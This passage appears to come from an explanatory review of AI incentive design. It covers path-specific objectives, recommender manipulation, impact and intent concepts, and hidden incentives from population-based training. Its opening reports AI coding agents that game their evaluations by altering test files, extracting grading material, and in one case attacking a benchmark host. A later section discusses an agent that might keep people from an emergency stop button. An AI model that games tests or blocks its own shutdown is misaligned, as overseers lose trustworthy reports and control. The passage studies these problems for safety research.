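Models tamper much less in some other benchmarks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), only one of three commercial coding agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, deleted or changed the test file. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), overall cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially in harder versions.

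Many of the 2026 cases that Rogero collects involve stealing answers instead of altering the scoring. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using elaborate methods to extract the grading material. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

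In these cases, the causal path runs from the model's action to what it knows, then to its answer and its score. Judging the answer by the original reward function doesn't remove the incentive, because a stolen answer scores as well as one the model worked out itself.

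## Path-specific objectives

Each of the designs against reward tampering leaves some effect of the agent's actions out of the agent's score. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt turned this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Designers choose which causal paths count, and training credits an action only for its effects along those paths. The method is meant for environments where the ordinary objective rewards harmful control and nobody knows how to write a better reward.

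### Delicate state

A part of the environment is delicate if it is subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are a likely example.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give five reasons why a state might be subtle:

- **There is no acceptable ranking.** It may be unethical to write down which political views a recommender should prefer its users to hold.
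- **The ranking is vague.** Some outcomes may be better than others, but the designers may not trust themselves to describe which.
- **The reward is unenforceable.** If the delicate state is the reward function itself, a modified function may no longer punish the agent for having modified it.
- **The reward is illegal.** A trading system that earned points for moving a market price might be guilty of market manipulation.
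- **The designers want separate roles.** Judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. Similarly, designers may leave a performance measure out of one agent's reward because another agent relies on it.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not solve the problem, as the recommender scored only on clicks showed.

### Stability

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box. Pressing the right spots opens it easily, but someone could fumble with it at random, or even use it as a mallet, without opening it.

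The paper also draws a parallel with computer security. Some websites make users type a phrase such as "delete my repo" before deleting a project, which prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit systems like this, where accidental harm is unlikely but deliberate harm is easy.

One example of ordinary behaviour that causes harm is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable. Every manipulable state can be harmed by some possible behaviour, so stability is a matter of degree and depends on which behaviours are likely. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for reward functions that engineers can isolate, and for political beliefs, which already withstand competing pressures. They offer no evidence for either case, and their recommender experiment, described below,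 uses an unstable environment.

### How the objective scores an action

The method divides the environment's state at each step into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which covers everything else. In the environment diagram, the action and both parts of the state can affect the reward and both parts of the next state.

To score a candidate action *a*, the designers choose a default action *ā* for comparison and a policy π that the agent is expected to follow afterwards. The calculation then has three steps:

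1. Work out how the delicate state would develop if the agent took the default action and then followed π.
2. Work out what would happen if the agent took action *a* and then followed π, but with the delicate state kept at the values from step 1.
3. Add up the rewards from step 2.

The result is

U_{π, Z_ā, a}

which is the total score under action *a* and policy π when the delicate state is what it would have been under *ā*. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this number minus the score of the default action. That score is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it does not change which action is best.

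If the plain post is the default in the recommender example, the objective scores each post as if the user were calm, as the frozen click model did, so the recommender shows plain posts. The objective counts the clicks an inflaming post loses directly but not the clicks it gains by agitating the user.

The recommender's behavior depends on the choice of default. If the inflaming post were the default, the objective would score each post as if the user were already agitated, giving the inflaming post 0.8 and the plain post 0.6. The recommender would then agitate every user, even though the objective doesn't reward agitating them.

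The objective removes only the agent's reward for its own influence on the delicate state. It does not require the agent to keep that state constant. If an election agitates some users, the recommender can still notice this and adjust its posts.

### Why the incentive disappears

The paper's Proposition 1 covers any environment with delicate and robust states. Deleting every arrow in the environment's diagram that runs from the current or a later action, or from a robust state at those steps, into the next delicate state gives a diagram that admits no instrumental control incentive on any later delicate state. The same proposition establishes that the path-specific objective for this edited diagram equals the score from the three-step calculation, apart from the constant.

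The first part follows from the graphical test. In the edited diagram, each delicate state still affects the next one, but the agent's action affects none of them, so no directed path runs from the action through a delicate state to the score.

Deleting only the arrows from actions to opinions would not be enough. If good recommendations make users visit more often, and frequent visits change their opinions, the action could still affect opinions through the number of visits, which is a robust state.

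The second part uses Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of path-specific effects. When an arrow is not on the chosen paths, the variable at its end receives as input the value that the variable at its start would have had under the default action. When this applies to every arrow from actions and robust states into the delicate state, the delicate state develops as it would have under the default action. Everything else responds to the real action as usual. Computing the ordinary score in this modified model therefore gives the same result as the three steps.

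An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is thus optimal for the ordinary score in the modified model. Analysts should therefore read the incentives from the edited diagram, which is the objective diagram. The environment diagram stays the same. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that the trained agent may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing something else.

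The edited diagram also removes the need to assume, as the designs against reward tampering do, that the reward function is private. If the reward function is the delicate state, the path-specific objective uses its default value everywhere, including when predicting how people react to it. The agent therefore gains nothing from how people react when the reward function changes.

### Estimating the default

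In practice, designers have to estimate how the delicate state would develop under the default. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to do this, and the table also includes ordinary training for comparison.

| Method | Value used for the delicate state | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would be if the agent followed a trusted policy | The designers can simulate the whole system |
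| State baseline | What a fixed rule predicts from the present state | The designers know how the delicate state tends to develop |
| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | The designers can record that value and expect little change |
| Ordinary training | What it will be under the agent's own policy | The incentive remains |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and the other two rules of thumb.

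The estimate must not depend on anything that the agent's action affects, because that would restore the path. It also must not depend on the agent's current policy, or the standard proofs that training converges no longer apply. An inaccurate estimate may lead the agent to choose worse actions, but it does not restore the incentive as long as the action cannot affect the estimate.

If part of the delicate state is hidden from the agent but known to the designers, the designers can compute the objective during training even though the agent cannot.

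#### Why experiments cannot measure the effect

If the effects last only one step, the score can be calculated from two experiments. The first measures users' opinions after the default post, and the second measures the click rate for each combination of post and opinion. The score is the average click rate, weighted by how common each opinion was in the first experiment.

This fails over several steps. Suppose a recommender shows post A or post B on Monday, with B as the default. Half of all users would return on Tuesday if shown A, and half would return if shown B. Anyone who returns on Tuesday is agitated by Wednesday. On Wednesday, only users who returned and are agitated click.

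To score post A, we need the proportion of users who would return after A and would also have been agitated after B, and so would have returned after B too. This proportion is 50% if the same half of users would return after either post, and 0% if the two halves do not overlap. Each user sees only one post on Monday, so no experiment can tell these cases apart.

The difficulty arises whenever an action affects a robust variable that then affects both the score and a later delicate state. Here that variable is whether the user returns on Tuesday. The score must be computed with its value after post A, and the delicate state with its value after post B. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when there is such a variable, and almost any realistic environment contains one.

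A simulator avoids the problem because it can run the same simulated user through both posts with the same background noise, but the answer is only as accurate as the simulator's assumptions about who would return in each case. Carey notes in his thesis that critics object to quantities of this kind because no experiment could test those assumptions, even in principle. In many cases, though, one can calculate upper and lower bounds on these quantities.

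### The barging example

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow and earns a small reward. The short route is fast, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the task ends | 1 point, and the task ends |
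| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, 0 points | Nothing happens |

The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10.

The path-specific agent uses a fixed-state baseline, so it scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, because the short way stays blocked in the calculation. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

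Deducting points for barging would work in an example this simple. The method is intended for delicate states where designers can't write such a penalty. But the example lets us judge the agents by a penalty they never saw during training, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt set at 11 points.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
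| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | Takes the long way unless the person has fallen in | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent has a 10% chance at each step of acting at random, so it sometimes barges by accident. Judging by the difference between its two scores, this happens in about one run in 20. Once the person is in the river, the agent responds by taking the short way and earns 10, because the fixed state is now "in the river". Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider this desirable in many cases, since an agent that still took the long way would do worse even after the penalty.

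Even if the agent could help the person out of the water, the objective would also give it no reason to do so, because it gives no credit for any influence on the person's position, good or bad.

### The recommendation experiment

The larger test used a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network chose articles for each user and learned from their clicks. Every click made that type of user slightly more likely to visit again, and every article shown made that type of user slightly more interested in its topic.

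The simulation ran 20 environments in parallel for 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, it copied the best-scoring networks over the worst. Without a safeguard, the recommender gradually encouraged predictable users to use the platform more and made their tastes even more predictable.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the assumption that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people like. They then changed the score that decided which networks to copy. Instead of users' actual preferences, the score used one of three estimates:

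- **Fixed state:** the preferences users had at the start
- **Policy baseline:** the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random
- **State baseline:** preferences in which each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular with them at every step

Averaged over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was comparable to ordinary training, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

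Preferences still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because users always became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender increases the drift even without an incentive to do so, because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. The environment is therefore unstable, and removing the incentive was not enough to protect the delicate state.

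Users' preferences were subtle because Farquhar, Carey and Everitt did not know what those preferences ought to be. For the same reason, they could not say how much drift would have been acceptable.

### Earlier designs as special cases

Several methods from earlier sections turn out to be path-specific objectives with different choices of delicate state and default.

| Method | Delicate state | Default |
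|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | Fixed state |
| Judging the future by the current reward function | The reward function | Fixed state |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function | Policy baseline, using a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the ratings | Policy baseline, using a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Context swapping | The users a recommender has influenced | Similar to a policy baseline, using other groups of users |

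Decoupled approval breaks the rule that the baseline should not depend on the agent's current policy. This helps explain why tampering could sometimes still spread with this method.

Context swapping, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed, moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it does not benefit from changing the previous group. This weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because each recommender eventually returns to the same users. In the experiment above, context swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced preference drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

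The method also builds on a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor that an agent could maximise a quantity while ignoring its effect through some channel. Taylor mostly considered single decisions, whereas the newer method covers delicate and robust states that affect each other over many steps.

These designs all depend on a condition that their inventors had not stated. A frozen preference model protects users only if their preferences are stable, and the other designs likewise require a stable reward function or rating process.

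### What the default leaves out

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences can change. One is "natural shifts reward", under which each action is evaluated by the preferences the user would have had if the system had done nothing. The paper describes the path-specific objective with a natural baseline as an example.

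The natural shifts objective can produce bad results even with perfect knowledge of the user. In one example, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets a better reaction at first, but users become disillusioned and enjoy the recommendations less afterwards. Under an ordinary objective with a long enough horizon, this loss counts against clickbait, and the recommender mostly shows news. The natural shifts objective removes both the credit and the penalty for changing users. It always scores clickbait by the reactions of users who are not yet disillusioned, so the recommender always shows clickbait.

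In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. An AI assistant that judges its actions by this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence him, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects.

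They also point out that the objective does not reward helping people change for the better. For a therapy chatbot or a teaching assistant, changing the user may be the whole purpose.

The default can be hard to choose. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as "doing nothing" but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A recommender has to show something, and whatever it shows will affect its users.

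*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also compares a user's preferences with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, but it limits the distance between the two, both at each step and in total over time. When preferences are not directly observable, it compares how users would act in a fixed situation. An objective that rewards influencing users would still reward it up to the limit. The advantage is that the limit also covers accidental influence, which a path-specific objective does not.

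### Tests since 2022

No one appears to have published a test of the full method on a large language model or a working recommender system. Carey, who helped develop the method, wrote in 2024 that it had reduced changes in users' preferences "at least in a toy model", and that few researchers had tried to apply such ideas in practice.

Recent experiments have tested methods closely related to path-specific objectives. Opryshko and colleagues' frozen reward model, which worked in most of their simulated tasks, is in effect a fixed-state baseline. MONA, by Farquhar and colleagues, removes credit for both robust and delicate later states, so designers do not need to decide which states are delicate or estimate a default. However, the agent also gets no credit for later results the designers want, such as loyal users, unless the overseer predicts them.

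A full path-specific objective requires much more information. The designers need a causal graph of the environment, so they have to decide how to divide the world into variables. They need some way to observe the delicate state, which is difficult when that state is a person's beliefs. They also have to decide which states count as delicate, which is partly a moral question.

Designers also need to know how the delicate state would develop without the agent's influence. Carey explains that they could get this from user data, which may be expensive, or from the agent's own causal model of how it affects users. But most leading AI systems do not use explicit causal models.

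Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argue that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. This suggests that designers might one day extract the necessary model from a capable agent. Carey doubts that this will be easy, because real systems are not that general and their knowledge is often spread over thousands or millions of weights. Even a model that correctly predicted the result of every intervention might not be enough. In the example of the two Monday posts, it would predict that half of users return after each post, but it would not show whether they are the same people.

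## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

A path-specific objective gives an agent no credit for changing the delicate state, but the agent may change it anyway. The recommender example shows this if we change one number. Suppose a calm user clicks on an inflaming post 55% of the time instead of 40%, perhaps because the post is also funny.

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
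| Plain post | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Inflaming post | 0.55 | 0.8 |

The frozen model predicts the clicks of a calm user, so it now gives the inflaming post 0.55 and the plain post 0.5. The recommender shows the inflaming post and agitates every user. Its score is 0.55 whatever happens to the user's real opinion, so it has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Yet it behaves as it would if the designers scored it on real clicks.

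Even with a much smaller margin, at a rate of 0.501, the recommender would still agitate everyone, because the objective gives no weight to opinion. Carey describes the same possibility for video recommenders, where the persuasive videos may be ones users would have clicked before their preferences changed.

Freezing the model prevents some manipulation. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives an example in which a site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as a suggestion doesn't appeal. Users click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first panda post with probability 0.4, but after reading it they click every further panda post. Five panda posts therefore earn 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn 0.97. An agent that ignores the change in taste expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows cats. But if users clicked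 the first panda post with probability 0.55, the same agent would expect 1.16 clicks, so it would show pandas and change users' taste.

Holtman also points out that the agent can only choose among the posts it has. If every post changes opinions, the user's opinion will change whichever one the agent chooses.

### The game-matching objection

Stuart Armstrong, who had helped design the counterfactual oracle, and Rebecca Gorman raised a harder problem in 2021. In their example, taken from a patent document about mobile games, a game pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, decides the item is the key to winning, and buys it.

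The system chooses the player's opponent and is scored on the money the player spends. The player's ranking of the items lies on the causal path from that choice to the spending. To remove the incentive to change this ranking, the designers instead score the system on what it predicts the player would buy with their original ranking.

In a first version of the game, a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword are equally good, and the player initially knows this. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. If the system predicts the purchase from the player's original ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

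In the second version, the expensive item is a mace. It is still no better than the longsword, but players use it differently, so watching a mace fighter also teaches the newcomer how to fight with one. Suppose the longsword costs $5 and the mace $20.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | $5 |
| Mace | Mace | Overrates the mace | $20 |
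| Mace | Mace | Original | Never observed |

To score the mace opponent, the system needs the value in the last row, but that case never occurs. Its data therefore fit two explanations equally well. The missing entry is $5 if the ranking determines what players buy, in which case the method works, and $20 if knowledge determines it. A system that has learned the second explanation will keep choosing mace opponents, and newcomers will keep overrating the mace.

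A larger data set might contain a few unusual players who learn to use the mace without changing their ranking. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks and doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are. The system would then choose opponents for everyone based on how artists behave. They also expect that systems which fill such gaps by generalising will favour the old manipulative choices, because the knowledge players gain from those choices is usually associated with high spending.

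None of this contradicts the graphical theorem, since the player's real ranking has no path to the score. But the prediction counts the ranking's effect as an effect of knowledge, so knowledge has become the kind of proxy that Carey and colleagues warned about, even though the designers reset the right variable.

### Side effects and disguised steering

One of the framework's developers agreed that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive, especially if the variable is statistically related to the score. The developer explained that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, and that the agent may influence other variables as a side effect of pursuing them. The group had added "instrumental" to the name in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper to emphasise this distinction.

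Armstrong replied that the danger went beyond side effects. He argued that when two variables carry information about each other, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one.

Adding a third post to the recommender example shows the difference. Suppose one frozen model has correctly learned what calm users click on, while another, like the model trained on the old recommender's logs, includes the effect of agitation on clicks.

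| Post | Prediction for a calm user | Prediction that includes the effect of agitation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mildly inflaming | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Strongly inflaming | 0.52 | 0.80 |

With the first model, the recommender shows the mildly inflaming post because calm users like it best, and the agitation is a side effect. With the second, it shows the strongly inflaming post, which scores highest because it agitates users the most. Neither score depends on the user's actual opinion, so the graphical test finds no incentive to control opinion in either case. The developers' reply describes the first case well, but in the second the recommender is as harmful as one that has the incentive.

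#### Resetting more variables

Holtman thought the objection came partly from an unusual way of drawing the diagram. In a more detailed version, knowledge is a separate variable that designers can reset in the same way as the ranking. The prediction then no longer gives the mace opponent credit for either change.

The opponent could still influence spending in other ways. For example, a strong opponent might steal the player's possessions, so that the player has to buy replacements. Designers could keep finding such effects and removing them from the score, but each removal would make the system worse at its job. Holtman notes that choosing opponents at random would be simpler if the aim is to make the system unable to raise spending. Resetting knowledge would also remove any credit for teaching players useful skills.

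Armstrong and Gorman instead propose not resetting a variable that the agent affects. Armstrong's earlier work used counterfactuals about a random future event, which carries no information about anything the agent does now. The erasure event in the counterfactual oracle is one such event. This approach works for forecasts that nobody needs to read, but not for pairing players with opponents in a game, because the pairing affects the players.

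### Indifference and indirect incentives

Holtman prefers to say that these designs suppress an incentive rather than remove it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* distinguishes a direct incentive, which runs along the path the designers have cut, from indirect incentives, which run along other paths to the score. Cutting a path makes the agent indifferent to a variable, in the sense that its expected score stays the same however we change the function that determines that variable.

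Holtman's agent has an input terminal for correcting its reward function and is indifferent to future signals from that terminal. But the terminal is also a physical object, so an agent tasked with making paperclips could take it apart for spare parts or turn its metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and providing an easier source of parts and scrap metal nearby.

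An emergency stop button has a similar problem. The agent plans as if pressing the button would not stop it, so it has no direct reason to guard the button. But it might find that it can make more paperclips by threatening people, and that threats work better if people can't reach the button. The incentive to keep people from the button then comes from how they react. Holtman argues that this incentive disappears if the agent predicts that people would always reach the button first.

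The graphical test can detect these incentives if the diagram has separate nodes for the signal and the terminal, or for the button's effect and people's access to it, because the terminal's metal and people's access both lie on paths to the score. A diagram with a single "terminal" node would not distinguish the signal from the terminal itself.

### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis, in a chapter written with Eric Langlois, Chris van Merwijk, Shane Legg and Tom Everitt, introduces a concept that includes side effects. It compares the value a variable takes under optimal policies with its value under a chosen baseline policy. There is an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

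δ(W_π(ε), W_π′(ε)) > c

for some setting ε of the background noise. Here W_π(ε) is the value W takes under π, δ measures the distance between two values, and c is a threshold above zero.

In the altered recommender, let the baseline be showing plain posts and the distance between calm and agitated be 1. With the frozen model, the only optimal policy shows the inflaming post, so the user ends up at distance 1 from the baseline. For any threshold below 1, there is an impact incentive on opinion but no instrumental control incentive.

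Whether there is an impact incentive depends on the baseline. With the original rate of 0.4, the frozen model leads the recommender to show plain posts, so there is no impact incentive relative to plain posts. There is one relative to inflaming posts, although the designers want users to be left calm.

#### The graphical test

A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if both that variable and at least one utility node are downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. If the decision can't affect the variable, the variable has the same value under every policy. If the decision can't affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy can leave the variable at its baseline value. When both are downstream, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and both nodes copy it. The only optimal policy then chooses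 1, and the variable differs from its value under a baseline that chooses 0.

The graph alone therefore provides little reassurance, because a decision almost always affects the score, and so in practice the test flags everything the agent can influence. To show that the agent has no incentive to control one of those variables, designers also need quantitative information.

#### Penalising the impact

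Designers can discourage impact by subtracting λ × δ from the score, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the altered recommender, a penalty above 0.05 makes plain posts optimal with the frozen model, but with real clicks the penalty would have to exceed 0.3.

The penalty adds a path from opinion to the score, which creates an instrumental control incentive on opinion. With the frozen model and a penalty of 0.1, showing plain posts earns 0.5, but it would earn only 0.4 if the user were agitated. The objective therefore rewards keeping users calm. If the baseline is a fixed value, such as "calm", the objective may also reward calming users who were agitated by something else.

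Carey thinks this may be desirable if the designers have a clear idea of what the variable should be, for example if they want a recommender to counter content creators' attempts to radicalise users. A path-specific objective is more appropriate if users should remain free to develop new interests and the only worry is deliberate manipulation.

Measuring the penalty requires knowing what each user would have thought under the baseline. Carey suggests instead comparing the distributions of opinions under the two policies, which an experiment can measure. But if the recommender agitated the calm half of its users and calmed the agitated half, the distributions would be identical even though everyone had changed.

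### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) takes the approach that Carey calls additive. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make another action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to receive the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to collect the insurance. He would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

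Formally, an agent following policy π intends to cause a set of outcomes Y if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}]

where the right side is the expected score under π̂ when the outcomes in Y are what they would have been under π. The definition can hold these outcomes fixed in only some settings of the noise, and it requires the set of outcomes and the set of settings to be as small as possible. Without this requirement, we could add the destroyed car to the insurance payment and count both as intended.

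The definition makes some distinctions that an instrumental control incentive does not:

- **Particular outcomes.** A robot surgeon performs a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. It intends the patient's survival but not their death, although both are values of the same variable.
- **The agent's beliefs.** Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.
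- **Particular circumstances.** A recommender scored on watch time intends the user to watch when its choice of video causes this, but not when the user has fallen asleep with the app running.

Ward and colleagues prove that their definition has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, so it also excludes the agitation caused by the frozen-model recommender. They exclude such side effects deliberately, but point to a broader legal notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain. Under that notion, someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers.

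#### When intent matters

Carey's subtractive intent, introduced earlier, helps predict when freezing a variable will change behaviour. In the two-post recommender, there is subtractive intent if the inflaming post would no longer beat the plain post without its effect on opinion. Freezing opinion removes that effect, so it removes the inflaming post's advantage exactly when there is subtractive intent.

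The table applies the concepts to both versions of the recommender, with plain posts as the baseline. The rates in the headings show how often a calm user clicks the inflaming post.

| | Rate 0.4, real clicks | Rate 0.4, frozen model | Rate 0.55, real clicks | Rate 0.55, frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post shown | Inflaming | Plain | Inflaming | Inflaming |
| Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Yes | No | Yes | No |
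| Subtractive intent to influence opinion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Impact incentive on opinion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the third column, the incentive exists because agitation raises the click rate from 0.55 to 0.8. But the inflaming post would be chosen even without this effect, so removing the incentive doesn't prevent the agitation.

#### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues also propose a test that requires no access to the agent's beliefs or goals. An observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with their definition if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strictly higher score.

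Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. When a user asked whether to take aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model told them to seek emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that the model intended the user to seek help.

In a case that was harder to interpret, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harm.

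*Instrumental Choices* (2026) addresses the problem of wording by putting most of the incentive in the agent's working environment. The prompt states the task, policy documents describe the official procedure, and logs or notes reveal a shortcut. Two versions both permit the shortcut, but it is useful in only one, so comparing them tests whether usefulness itself changes the agent's behaviour.

The result also depends on which outcome the observer fixes. In the original recommender scored on real clicks, making agitation certain would not change which post it shows, since the recommender has no additive intent to influence opinion. Keeping the user calm would make it switch to the plain post. With the altered rate, it would show the inflaming post in both tests, so the observer would have to measure users' opinions to discover the harm.

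### When the absence of an incentive protects a variable

An agent can't harm a variable it can't affect, whatever its objective. If it can affect the variable, removing the incentive to do so helps most when harmful actions have few other advantages under the objective. For example, calm users dislike the inflaming post, so showing it is a losing choice under the frozen model.

Protection also depends on how many ordinary actions cause harm. Suppose a recommender chooses from 1,000 posts, only one of which agitates users, and calm users' tastes are unrelated to which post it is. A recommender scored by an accurate frozen model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the agitating post. One scored on real clicks would choose it every time if agitation raised clicks enough. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* requires this kind of stability, in which few ordinary actions cause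 harm.

If 300 of the posts agitated users, the chance would be 30%, and higher if calm users tended to like those posts. Small risks also add up over repeated choices. If each fresh set of 1,000 posts contained one agitating post, a recommender that made 100 choices would have about a 9.5% chance of showing at least one. That paper's recommendation experiment was an extreme case, because almost every recommendation changed users' tastes.

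None of this helps if the score already includes the effect that the designers meant to exclude. Carey cites a 2022 method by Micah Carroll and co-authors that, under certain assumptions, estimates what users would have clicked on without the recommender's influence. It infers users' hidden opinions from gradual changes in their behaviour over long interactions. In the mace example, a single match changes the player's ranking and knowledge together, so there is no gradual change that could be used to separate them.

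## Paths the diagram leaves out

The graphical test can rule out an incentive to control a variable only relative to the arrows that an analyst has drawn. If the diagram covers one training step, the proof applies only to that step. But developers usually run that step inside a longer process of comparing models and keeping some of them, and which models they keep may depend on effects that the step ignores.

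Suppose a company trains ten versions of the recommender on the frozen click model, so training gives no credit for agitating users. Each month, the company keeps the version with the most real clicks and replaces the others with copies of it. If one version happens to show inflaming posts and gets 0.8 clicks per post while the others get 0.5, the company keeps that version. The monthly choice therefore adds a path through the user's opinion that the training step lacks.

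### A learner trained to ignore the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour however much capacity and experience it had. For example, a model could improve its test score by memorising the test set, and developers hide that incentive by keeping the test set out of training. Changing the training process can reveal a hidden incentive.

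The main test is a game in which the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and the learner's reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5.

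Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so training credits each action only with its immediate reward and the learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it represents giving up immediate reward to make the environment more favourable, as a recommender would by making its users easier to predict.

They then placed population-based training around the learner, a method that trains many learners at once and compares them every T steps. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In this test, it ranked learners by their reward on the last of the T steps.

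The learners almost never settled on cooperation without population-based training, but they often did with it when the population was large and the interval short. The reward and the discount factor were the same in both cases.

### The inner step and the whole loop

The diagram of the inner training step has three nodes.

| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Previous action | Chance | Nothing in the diagram |
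| Present action | Decision | Nothing in the diagram |
| Present reward | Utility | Previous action, present action |

The only directed path from the decision goes straight to the present reward, so the test rules out a control incentive on anything else.

Population-based training chooses among whole learners. For an interval of two steps, its diagram is as follows.

| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from |
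|---|---|---|
| Learner's parameters | Decision | Nothing in the diagram |
| First action | Chance | Learner's parameters |
| Second action | Chance | Learner's parameters, first action |
| Second reward | Utility | First action, second action |

The arrow between the actions is there because the inner step updates the learner after its first action. The diagram now contains the path

parameters → first action → second reward

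so the test flags the first action. If we ignore the updates, the best learner cooperates both times and earns 0 on the second step. If we keep its second action but replace the first with defection, the reward falls to −1, so the incentive exists.

Krueger and colleagues found the same problem in supervised learning. Their learner predicts two random numbers with an average of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first number makes the second number 0 at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected total squared error of 2, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second reduces it to about 1.25. Ordinary training did not produce this strategy, but population-based training with many learners often did.

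### Cooperation without a longer horizon

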